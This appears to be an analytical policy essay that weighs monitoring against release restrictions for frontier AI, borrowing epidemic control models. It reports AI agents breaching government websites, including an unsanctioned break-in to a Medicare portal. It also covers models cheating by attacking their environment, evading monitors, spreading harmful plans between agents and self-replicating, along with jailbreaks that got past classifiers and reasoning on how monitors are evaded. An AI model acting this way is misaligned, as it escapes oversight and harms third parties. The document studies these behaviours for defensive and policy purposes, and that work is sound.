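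The release of Astra to customers followed the same pattern. OpenAI delayed parts of it for several weeks, then decided that its safeguards were sufficient. These included training the model to refuse more harmful requests, extra protection against misuse, and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. In the terms used for lockdowns, this was partial replacement, because general access opened 27 days after the August warning while the most dangerous capabilities stayed restricted. The exchange carries some risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the monitors in tests that told it to try.

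In the two remaining cases, monitoring did not replace the restriction. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as having its strongest safeguards so far, with better protection against repeated misuse, but the government still asked for a limited preview. GPT-6.1 Astra would presumably have run under the monitoring that OpenAI had introduced for all Astra-class models a few weeks earlier, but the company still held it back. This is consistent with OpenAI's position in *Path to Astra* that such safeguards "cannot replace good alignment", meaning that a model has to behave as its developer intends even when nothing stops it from doing otherwise.

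The concern behind GPT-6.1 was the model's own behaviour, whereas Anthropic was concerned about misuse by customers. Monitoring is probably a better replacement for release restrictions when the concern is misuse, because few customers are attackers and a filter can stop them without affecting the rest. If the model itself tends to deceive people or exceed its instructions, every customer may encounter the problem, so fixing the model makes more sense.

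### Evaluation and monitoring in practice

Developers now use evaluations to justify both imposing and lifting restrictions. OpenAI used its tests of Astra for both purposes within a month. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI classified Astra as critical based on these results and on work by security experts, who saw the model break out of a well-protected browser.

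Other tests supported the release. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard security tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. These results are encouraging, but they can quickly go out of date. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 more deceptive less than four weeks after it had called Astra its most aligned model so far.

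"Monitoring of use" covers two activities that a proposal should distinguish. Misuse monitoring looks for customers who want to do harm. OpenAI also has the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky. Misalignment monitoring looks for a model that exceeds its instructions, whoever the customer is. OpenAI applies misalignment monitoring whenever customers use Astra with tools. If the system pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a company's software uses the model directly, the task stops. Both kinds of monitoring meet the requirement that somebody or something intervenes, but misalignment monitoring can't replace misuse monitoring because the user who reviews a paused action may be the attacker.

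Embedded outside evaluators are newer. They work inside a company with access similar to that of its employees, and they check the developer instead of individual users. Anthropic has taken in staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, from SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and from the consultancy Accenture. Amodei (2026) describes this as a voluntary commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Ortutay's summary of his proposals, the evaluators independently assess a developer's safety practices.

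An embedded evaluator doesn't catch attackers, so it can't replace a restriction by itself, but it could make replacing a restriction with monitoring more credible. If Anthropic ends its pause, an evaluator with access to its internal tests could report whether the classifiers improved. The evaluators' task would have to include the classifiers, and the evaluators would have to be free to publish an unfavourable result before the release.

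Incident reporting comes last, after monitoring has failed or has caught something too late. By late September OpenAI had admitted that its agents had breached several American government websites and an Australian health statistics site, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI took far too long to reveal the breach there, according to a report that Kobie cites. Like case counts in an epidemic, incident reports show whether harm is growing and which cases detection misses. A government that relies on them to decide when to bring back a restriction needs them quickly.

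### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains how to comply. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

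| | Tests before release | Monitoring of use | Outside evaluators | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Required, including simulated attacks | Part of the duty to reduce risk; explicit in the Code | Usually required by the Code | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| California | Developer publishes its method and a summary of results | No general duty | Developer states how far it used them | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
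| New York (from 2027) | Much as in California | No general duty | Much as in California | 72 hours |
| US federal government | Voluntary review | No general duty | Encouraged | No general duty |

Only the European rules come close to describing monitoring as a substitute for restriction. The Code's examples of suitable safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users, and widening access gradually as monitoring results come in. A developer may choose among them as long as the remaining risk is acceptable, so in principle it can offer monitoring instead of limiting access to vetted users. The developer first judges what is acceptable, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act with fines, and it can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers that use monitoring must still meet their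 testing and incident reporting obligations.

California and New York impose no release restriction that monitoring could replace. An early version of the New York bill would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed the ban. California instead requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. If a company writes in its framework that it will not release a certain kind of model until its monitoring passes a given test, that promise becomes enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The company may later change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

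Federal arrangements are mostly voluntary. An executive order from June 2026 asks certain developers to submit new models for government review before release. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group on internet policy, sees potential problems in the growing ties between AI developers and national security agencies. Amodei notes that a White House accord has encouraged embedded evaluators across the industry, and he wants Congress to require this and other practices by law. He also wants models without adequate safeguards to be blocked. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly proposes letting the government stop the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. For now, officials depend on developers' cooperation. They asked for the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and got it, but they did not have to say what monitoring would have made that preview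 unnecessary.

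## Rewriting the epidemic model for AI harms

In an epidemic, a planner can calculate how much testing would make a lockdown unnecessary, because infections stop growing once lockdown and testing together satisfy (1 − δ)(1 − q) = 1/R0. Whether a similar formula works for AI depends on how the harm arises. Some harms spread from one case to the next like a virus, others come from people acting independently, and a few would be so severe that even one case is too many.

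### Epidemic models in AI research

Researchers have applied epidemic models to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. Schastlivaia and Karjauv (2025) studied attacks that pass from agent to agent with an SEIR model, which extends the SIR model with a group of "exposed" agents that an attack has compromised but that do not yet act maliciously. They estimated R0 for eight uses of agents, from 0.002 in critical infrastructure to 2.35 in academic research, and named detection as the most effective way to lower it. The estimates are rough because some of the inputs are guesses. In their formula, R0 is the transmission rate divided by the rate at which agents leave the infected group, so doubling the rate of leaving lowers R0 as much as halving the transmission rate. Detection is therefore the better measure only if it is easier to improve detection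 than to reduce transmission.

Researchers have also applied optimal control to computer security. *Cyber Risk Management and Mitigation via Controlled Stochastic SIS Dynamics* (2025) models malware with two controls, one of which applies to infected and uninfected computers alike, much as a lockdown applies to everyone. Other researchers borrow from public health to measure AI risks but don't ask how to control them. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025) proposes standard scores for detecting risks in how experts use AI. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort types of AI incident into six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated", and match each phase with policy measures.

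None of these works weighs limits on who may use an AI model against monitoring, the way the French epidemic model weighs lockdown against testing. The matches in this table are therefore an untested proposal.

| Epidemic | AI counterpart | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | A harmful attempt, or an agent or computer that has come under harmful control | Partial | Some harms spread from case to case, but others start with a separate decision each time |
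| Contact | Use of the model | Partial | An infection needs two people, whereas one person can misuse a model alone |
| Lockdown | Release restriction | Close | Both limit everyone because nobody knows who is dangerous |
| Test | Monitoring of use | Close | Both look for individual cases, although attackers try to avoid detection |
| Isolation | Blocking a request, closing an account or disconnecting an agent | Partial | An attacker can come back with a new account or use another model |
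| Recovery | Cleaning a computer or correcting an agent | Partial for harm that spreads, absent for misuse | Recovery may not bring immunity, and an attacker who fails can try again |
| Hospital capacity | The number of incidents that responders can handle | Partial | A limit above zero makes sense only for harm that people can contain or repair |
| Planner | Developers and governments | Absent | Nobody controls every model |

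Isolation works only if there is a case to isolate. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes cascades in financial markets in which AI agents react to prices that other agents have moved. Nobody has tampered with any of the agents, so looking for compromised ones can't stop the cascade. One suggested remedy is a circuit breaker, which halts trading for everyone. For this kind of harm, monitoring individual agents can't replace a general restriction.

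Recovery has only a weak counterpart in AI, which matters because an epidemic without a vaccine ends through immunity. An AI agent that has returned to safe behaviour can adopt the same harmful plan again the next time it encounters it. After a serious loss of control, responders may also be unable to tell whether they have removed the AI completely. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the only certain remedy is to leave some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely, which is extremely costly. The closest counterpart to a vaccine is a software patch, which removes the flaw that an attack exploits.

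### Harm that spreads

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. The epidemic formula applies directly to worms, but the rates are usually much higher than for a disease. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how quickly defenders would have had to react to contain it.

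Each infected computer contacted ten random internet addresses per second. With 360,000 vulnerable computers among about 4.3 billion addresses, roughly one contact in 12,000 reached a vulnerable computer, so an infected computer infected another every 20 minutes. In the French model of COVID-19, an undetected person infects another every 2.3 days, over 160 times as long.

Moore and colleagues compared two defences, counting each as fully effective if it kept infections below 1% of vulnerable computers after a day. One of them, blacklisting, blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected, much like isolating individual patients. It worked only if the whole network blocked each computer within 20 minutes of its infection. At that limit R = 1, because each infected computer infects one other in 20 minutes.

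Content filtering instead blocks any message that contains the worm's code. It worked with a reaction time of up to two hours. The worm spreads freely until filtering starts, but then a single description of it is enough to stop every copy. Health workers have no equivalent, because finding one infected person doesn't reveal who the others are. But if users share a method for misusing a model, a developer may be able to block it for everybody after recognising it once.

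Faster worms are harder to contain with either defence. To contain a worm that makes 1,000 contacts per second, content filtering has to begin within about two minutes, which rules out any human decision.

These results assume that every computer on the internet takes part. Moore and colleagues also simulated filters in only the 100 largest networks, which covered 99.7% of the routes between networks and 98.9% of those between individual vulnerable computers. A worm making 100 contacts per second could still infect 18% of vulnerable computers within a day, however fast the filters reacted. Such a small gap matters because, at that speed, an infected computer would infect about 720 others in a day if nothing stopped it. If technicians need a day to clean a computer, R0 is about 720. The threshold for undetectable infections is then 1/720, so the filters must miss less than 0.14% of transmission.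 For COVID-19 in France, the threshold is 30%.

An AI-driven worm could weaken content filtering further. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm's code changes with every copy, filters might need a separate description of it for each infected computer, which would make filtering no better than blacklisting. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to plan a different attack on each computer, and tested it in an isolated network of 33 machines (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). It copied itself to an average of 62% of the network over fifteen one-week runs, and fixing any one flaw would not have stopped it.

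The worm was much slower than Code-Red. It grew from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every 1.6 days on average, which is not far from the initial doubling time of COVID-19 in France. Its growth may have been faster at first, because a small network soon runs out of targets. But defenders facing a worm like this might have days to react instead of minutes.

The worm ran an open-weight model on the computers it had taken over, so the model's developer had no requests to inspect and no account to close. Monitoring by the developer can't replace a release restriction for this kind of harm, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't inspect or cut off copies run on other computers. Only the owners of the attacked networks can still detect and isolate infected machines.

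AI systems might also spread without being told to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate in its tests. If copies of a system did spread beyond the computers they started on, no single action would shut them all down.

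### Agents that influence each other

Harmful behaviour can also spread between agents through the messages and files they exchange, without any copying. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) models this as an epidemic. It cites an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

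Wu and colleagues distinguish between inventing a harmful plan and adopting one from another agent. In 20 test scenarios, four AI systems did harm in 0 to 5% of normal tasks. When the researchers gave them another agent's half-finished harmful work and told them to continue, they did harm in 40 to 95% of cases. Those rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the systems received the same harmful goal as a direct request.

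In the simplest version of this model, R0 is the number of agents that receive an affected agent's work before somebody stops it, multiplied by the chance that each one adopts the plan. If the rate of harm in the tests is a fair estimate of that chance, R0 exceeds 1 once an agent hands work to three others, even at the lowest rate of 40%. The experiment shows that testing agents one at a time on ordinary tasks can miss most of the danger. It is not evidence that an outbreak would occur, because it covers only one step of the chain and the researchers produced the harmful work on purpose. Wu and colleagues recommend cutting unintended connections between agents and training agents to reject harmful plans.

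Published R0 values for agents may use different units from those for diseases. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects values of 2.0 to 4.2 for attacks that spread between agents, similar in size to those for COVID-19, but it counts new infections per round of communication rather than over the whole infection. In one scenario, only 5% of infected agents recover in each round, so an agent stays infected for 20 rounds on average and the usual reproduction number is at least 40. At 40, detection would have to catch 97.5% of cases in time to stop the spread, rather than the 50% implied by a value of 2.0. The high reproduction number also explains why about 95% of agents are infected in the long run in that scenario, even at the lowest rate of spread.

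Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, come closest to a trade-off between the size of a release and detection. In their model, a group of agents tries to take over computers in order to run more agents, while defenders shut down a fixed share of the group in each round. The group grows if its chance of success is above a critical value, p_crit. This is the share of agents lost per round divided by the number that each agent adds after a success. Larger groups succeed more often because they divide the work, so there is a critical group size:

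N_crit = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/b)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents in a test, and b measures how much agents gain from working together. In an example with invented values, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, p_crit is 20% and b is 0.035. The tested group would die out, but a group of more than about 463 identical agents would grow. An overloaded contact tracing system has the same kind of tipping point.

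The formula also gives the effect of better detection. If defenders in the example shut down agents 25% faster, p_crit rises from 20% to 25% and the critical size increases about sixfold, from 463 to about 2,900. But the result is just as sensitive to the other inputs, and doubling b to 0.07 lowers the original critical size from 463 to 86. Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for discussion, not a prediction. They recommend "population pacing", increasing the number of agents gradually and measuring how their abilities grow. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but it has published results on security tasks only for groups of up to 16.

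### Independent misuse

Suppose people who don't know each other try to use a model for fraud or to break into computers. Stopping one attempt has no effect on the others. There is no reproduction number to push below 1, so the attempts don't die out. The aim can only be to keep successful attempts to a number that responders can handle.

Let V be the number of serious attempts per month if a developer releases the model without restriction. A release restriction prevents a share δ of them, and monitoring stops a share q of the rest in time. The number that get through is V(1 − δ)(1 − q), which must not exceed the capacity limit K. Dividing by V gives

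(1 − δ)(1 − q) ≤ K/V

The left-hand side is the same as for an epidemic, because in both cases each measure acts on what the other lets through. The right-hand side is different. In an epidemic it is 1/R0, which depends on how contagious the disease is, and the number of hospital beds affects only how many people can be infected at once. For independent misuse, the right-hand side depends directly on the responders' capacity.

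The required catch rate can therefore be much higher for AI harms than for an epidemic. With an R0 of 3.3, testing can replace lockdown if it catches 70% of cases in time. If responders can handle only one attempt in a hundred, monitoring has to catch 99% of attempts to replace the release restriction. The table compares the restriction strength needed in these two examples.

| Share caught in time (q) | Lockdown needed (R0 = 3.3) | Release restriction needed (K/V = 1%) |
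|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 98% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 |

Monitoring that catches half of all attempts allows almost no easing in the last column, even though it halves the harm at any given level of restriction. Half of the easing comes from raising q from 98% to 99%. Under these assumptions, a developer that improves its monitoring from 50% to 90% prevents a great deal of harm but still can't offer this as a reason for general release.

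A short lapse in monitoring also does less damage than a lapse in epidemic testing, as long as misuses are independent and the harm doesn't spread. If testing in France catches 60% of cases instead of 70%, R rises to 1.3 and infections grow exponentially. If monitoring catches 98% of attempts instead of 99%, twice as many get through, but the number stays at that level. But monitoring may always be needed, because attackers don't become immune. It can end only if the model stops being useful to them, for instance because defenders have fixed the flaws it can find.

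A developer also needs some margin, since attempts don't arrive evenly. In an invented example, there are 200 attempts per month and responders can handle two. If monitoring stops 99% of attempts, an average of two get through each month, but more than two get through in about a third of months. For that to happen in only one month in 20, monitoring would have to stop about 99.6%.

### A single irreversible disaster

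If a successful attempt could cause a harm as severe as a pandemic, the acceptable monthly number, K, is zero, and only perfect monitoring or a complete restriction would meet the condition. A decision-maker who accepts some risk has to limit the probability of a disaster instead.

If n attempts a year each have a chance p of causing a disaster when nobody stops them, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about

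1 − (1 − p)^(n(1 − δ)(1 − q))

The exponent is the number of attempts that are not stopped. The table uses an invented example with no release restriction and 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success if not stopped.

| Share of attempts stopped | Attempts left per year | Chance of a disaster within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 63% |
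| 99.9% | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% |

Stopping 95% of cases would be more than enough to control COVID-19 without a lockdown, but in the model for AI harms it still leaves a disaster within ten years almost certain. Even stopping 99.9% leaves a risk many people would consider unacceptable.

A restriction that prevents 90% of attempts, combined with monitoring that catches 99% of the rest, gives the same 1% annual risk as using only monitoring that catches 99.9% of attempts. The combination is safer if the monitoring is worse than expected. If monitoring catches only 90%, the annual risk is 10% with the restriction and 63% without it.

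The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. Wu and colleagues use the same formula for the chance that at least one agent in a large group goes wrong, and they warn that shared instructions or a common model can make failures cluster. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that attackers find and share a method that the monitor never recognises. If they did, almost all 1,000 attempts would get through, and a disaster would be nearly certain. This possibility would raise the annual risk from 1% to about 6%.

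A government can ease a lockdown, watch the number of patients and lock down again if it rises. For an irreversible harm, the first clear signal may be the disaster itself. Near misses can give some warning, but only if people hear about them quickly. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between incidents with self-driving cars and their reports in a public database that relies largely on the media. They also stress that the phase "no evidenced occurrence" reflects the limits of detection and doesn't show that a harm is absent. A year without a disaster is also weak evidence of safety, because even with an annual risk of 10%, nine years out of ten would pass without one on average.

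### People adapt to detection

A virus changes only through mutation and selection, while an attacker can learn what a monitor blocks and try something else the same day. The share of attempts caught in time may therefore fall after a developer begins to rely on monitoring. If K/V is 1% and the share caught drops from 99% to 95% as attackers learn, five times as many attempts get through, and the developer would need a restriction that prevents 80% of attempts to offset the drop.

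People also respond to public health measures, so the contrast with epidemics is only partial. *Optimal Control of an SIR Model with Noncompliance as a Social Contagion* (2025) studies an epidemic in which refusal to follow the rules also spreads from person to person. If the government cannot curb this refusal, its other measures are only about one-sixth as effective. But most people who ignore a lockdown are not trying to infect anyone, whereas an attacker looks for the cases where detection fails.

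One way to include this in the model is to let the attacker make choices too. *Agency Problems and Adversarial Bilevel Optimization under Uncertainty and Cyber Threats* (2025) uses an SIR model of computer infections in which a hacker chooses how to attack while a company chooses how much to protect its computers. A planner using this approach would take the value of q after attackers have responded, rather than the value from a test they have never seen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns that monitoring signals can become outdated as models and their users change together.

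Adaptation can also reduce harm, because some attackers will give up if they expect to be caught, which lowers V. It also affects restrictions, since people can steal an approved user's account. Monitoring is probably more vulnerable to it, because an attacker with ordinary access can test the monitoring repeatedly, while someone without access has to gain it first.

An AI model may become better at avoiding detection. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the research group EleutherAI, simulates a race between systems that detect and correct misbehaviour and AI that evades them while helping to build its successors. With the central estimates, misbehaviour settles at about 25% of AI work, above the 10% chosen as the danger line. Detection and correction would have to be three to six times as effective to bring it just below that line. EleutherAI acknowledges that the simulation treats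 all misbehaviour as if later AI systems inherited it, which isn't true today. If they inherit only a fraction of it, the problem stays small.

### Rivals are not one planner

The French model has one government that chooses both testing and lockdown and bears all the costs. In AI, each developer decides about its own models, and attackers can choose which model to use. Suppose two equally capable models each attract half of all attempts, and monitoring catches 99% of attempts on one and 80% on the other. Then 10.5% of all attempts get through, and improving the better monitor to 99.9% lowers this only to about 10%. If all attackers move to the less protected model, 20% get through, however good the other model's monitor is.

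Rival models weaken restrictions in the same way. If a developer's restriction prevents 90% of attempts with its own model, but half of the people it stops succeed with a rival's model instead, the overall restriction strength is 0.45. *After Mythos*, from the US policy group ARI, expects several other developers to match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos within weeks or months of its announcement. It calls Anthropic's decision to withhold the model responsible but voluntary, and says little would force the next developer to do the same.

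This supports lifting restrictions only if the rival model is already available, equally capable and no better protected, so that the harm would happen anyway. Until then, the restriction still prevents attempts. Even afterwards, a developer that removes its own safeguards makes it easier for attackers to find an unprotected model.

Governments have the same problem in a pandemic when travellers bring the virus back from a country with weaker measures, but they can at least test arrivals at the border. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues for an international body that would monitor what highly capable AI agents do in practice, and says that the institutional response to loss of control should be monitoring, not regulation. EleutherAI suggests that a reliable early warning system could "partially substitute" for central control of the industry, because anyone can act on a warning. But neither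 proposal provides the missing planner. A shared warning reduces harm only if developers or governments respond to it, and each may prefer to leave that burden to others.

### Inspecting every use

Supporters of monitoring can reply that the comparison with COVID-19 understates what monitoring can do. Finding a quarter of infected people each day by random testing would have taken almost 17 million tests a day in France. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can check every request and every answer before the user receives anything. It doesn't have to wait for laboratory results or rely on people to volunteer for tests or agree to stay at home.

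This advantage removes the main reason testing fell short in the pandemic. Monitoring can require substantial computing power, but it doesn't require large numbers of contact tracers. The worm simulations also support the argument, because content filtering, which inspects every message, could react six times more slowly than blacklisting and still succeed.

Attackers may also need many requests to do serious harm, and each request gives the monitor another chance to detect them. If an attempt takes ten requests and the monitor has a 37% probability of detecting each one, it will detect at least one request in 99% of attempts. A mediocre monitor could then meet even the strict condition in the table, provided that the first alarm comes before any serious harm and the developer then stops the whole attempt.

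The argument is weakest in assuming that the ten chances are independent. An attacker who finds a wording that the monitor misses can use it for all ten requests, just as repeating a test doesn't help if it always misses the same infections. Attackers can also divide a task into steps that look harmless, or spread the steps over several accounts and models so that no developer sees the whole attempt. Inspecting every request to a hosted model doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect the harmful ones, and it doesn't cover open-weight or stolen copies.

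## Measuring what monitoring catches and what defenders can absorb

For independent misuse, monitoring can replace a release restriction only if (1 − δ)(1 − q) ≤ K/V. Applying this condition requires estimates of the share of attempts caught in time (q), the number of successful attempts responders can handle (K) and the total number of attempts (V). It also requires knowing how much use monitoring can't cover and how many false alarms staff can check.

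Developers have published test results and detailed accounts of single incidents, but rates from real use are much harder to find. Rao and colleagues concluded that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems were only beginning to emerge, after reviewing 87 papers and holding three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

### The share of attempts caught

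*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest figures on how much misuse classifiers catch. It tested a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, using 10,000 machine-written prompts meant to trick the model into answering. Without the classifiers 86% of the prompts worked, and with them 4.4% did, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. If responders can handle only one such attempt in a hundred, a developer with this catch rate still needs a restriction that prevents 80% of attempts.

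People who keep trying are a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for about a week, four of 339 participants got past it on all eight levels of the challenge. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute says the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. These times can't be converted into a value of q, but they suggest how much skill and patience an attacker needs.

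A catch rate measured in a test applies to real use only if the test attempts resemble the real ones. As an invented example, suppose a monitor catches 99% of clumsy attempts and 50% of skilled ones, and 2% of attempts are skilled. It catches 98% overall, but skilled attackers account for about half of the misses. If skilled attackers are the only ones who can do serious damage, the relevant value of q is 50%.

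In real use, a developer can count the attempts it caught but not the ones it missed. Checking random conversations won't help much if only one in a million is harmful, because reviewers would have to read a million to find one on average. Epidemiologists have a better method, borrowed from biologists who count wild animals, which estimates unreported cases by comparing two independent ways of finding cases. If a live monitor finds 80 real attempts, a later audit finds 60, and 48 are on both lists, the monitor found 48 of the audit's 60, or 80%. The total is then about 80/0.8 = 100 attempts, which also gives an estimate of V. If the monitor and the audit tend to miss the same cases, however, the estimated total will be too low and the monitor's estimated catch rate too high.

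The catch rate also depends on how much activity the monitor covers. OpenAI's internal misalignment monitoring applies to training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing power this represents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If cases are evenly spread, a monitor that covers half of all activity and catches 95% of the cases there catches less than half of the total. Without the share, we also can't use the 20% overhead to work out how much monitoring adds to OpenAI's total computing. If OpenAI monitors a tenth of its computing, for example, monitoring adds only 2% to the total.

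### From detection to a stop

Detecting a harmful attempt prevents damage only if someone stops it soon enough. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for the company's research workloads that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It connects to every research workload that runs a model, and it stops the models if the system itself fails. OpenAI announced it on 9 November 2026, according to its *Safety* news page.

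The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes those earlier steps as of August. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaced. If the alert pointed to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If these targets still apply, a stop can take about an hour, and the 35 seconds are about 1% of that. All three figures apply to OpenAI's own work, not to customers, and the two half-hours are targets rather than measured results.

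Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm happens. The epidemic formula q = λ/(λ + γ) gives a rough estimate of the share of attempts stopped in time. If the monitor flags every attempt and both times vary randomly around their averages, as in the epidemic model, that share is T/(T + D), where T is the average time until the damage and D is the average time until the stop. If OpenAI takes an hour on average to stop an attempt, it would stop 99% of attempts that take an average of a week to do damage, half of those that take an hour, and 14% of those that take ten minutes. A worm that spread as fast as Code-Red would multiply about twentyfold in an hour.

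Misuse classifiers avoid most of this delay when they block an answer before the user receives it. The hour's delay matters for cases that need human judgement, and for agents that act on other computers while staff discuss the alert.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how much longer the whole process can take. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

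| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
| Prime minister makes it public | 23 September | 96 |

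More than half of the 96 days may have passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. The company found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency that owned the portal. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) describes the breach as the latest of several incidents that the company did not know about for months.

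The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) also reports that the agents did not access individual medical records. But during those weeks OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach and the government hadn't heard of it, so neither could have limited the damage if it had been worse. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

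A detection rate that counted every incident OpenAI eventually found would include this breach as a success, although nobody stopped it. A developer that reports a detection rate should therefore also report how long detection took. The agent broke in around 4 to 5 a.m., so even a one-hour response might have been too late to prevent the breach, but it would have allowed OpenAI to warn the agency the same day.

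The breach is weak evidence of how well OpenAI detects misuse by customers, because it happened in an internal run with reduced safeguards. It is better evidence about incident reporting.

OpenAI has since said it aims to publish such incidents within six business days if they are simple and within twelve if they need a minor investigation, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It disclosed six incidents along with the new procedure on 16 September. The oldest dated from the previous October, so it had taken about eleven months to become public.

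If the twelve-day target had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, the public would have known by 28 August, almost four weeks earlier. But the breach would probably have gone on the slower track for complex cases involving third parties, and Fried and Sabin give no deadline for that track. The targets also can't shorten the time it takes to notice an incident. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed the incidents partly on models improving faster than the company had expected and partly on its own practices. OpenAI said it had lacked sufficient security controls to catch them.

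### What outside evaluators can measure

An outside evaluator who tests a monitor with harmful requests needs many attempts to establish a high catch rate. If a monitor catches 99% of attempts, the chance that it catches n independent ones in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about n = 300. An evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that the catch rate is at least 99% therefore needs about 300 attempts without a miss. For 99.9% it takes about 3,000, and for 99.99% about 30,000. The attempts also have to differ, because an evaluator who rewords the same trick 3,000 times learns a lot about how well the monitor catches that trick but very little about how well it catches others.

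Evaluators rarely have enough time for this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often have only days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running 300 varied and realistic attacks in five working days would mean 60 a day. Software can generate far more attacks, but they may not resemble a skilled attacker's.

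How well evaluators can measure a monitor also depends on their access. With black-box access, they can send requests and read the answers but can't examine the model's internals. If a harmful request fails, they may not know whether the monitor blocked it, the model refused it, or the model was unable to help. Charnock and colleagues describe how developers can solve this by giving evaluators a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and letting them switch off its classifiers. Evaluators can then measure the monitor's contribution by running the same attacks with and without it. Those who can test only the public product have to test all its safeguards together, and limits on the number of requests may keep them from collecting enough data.

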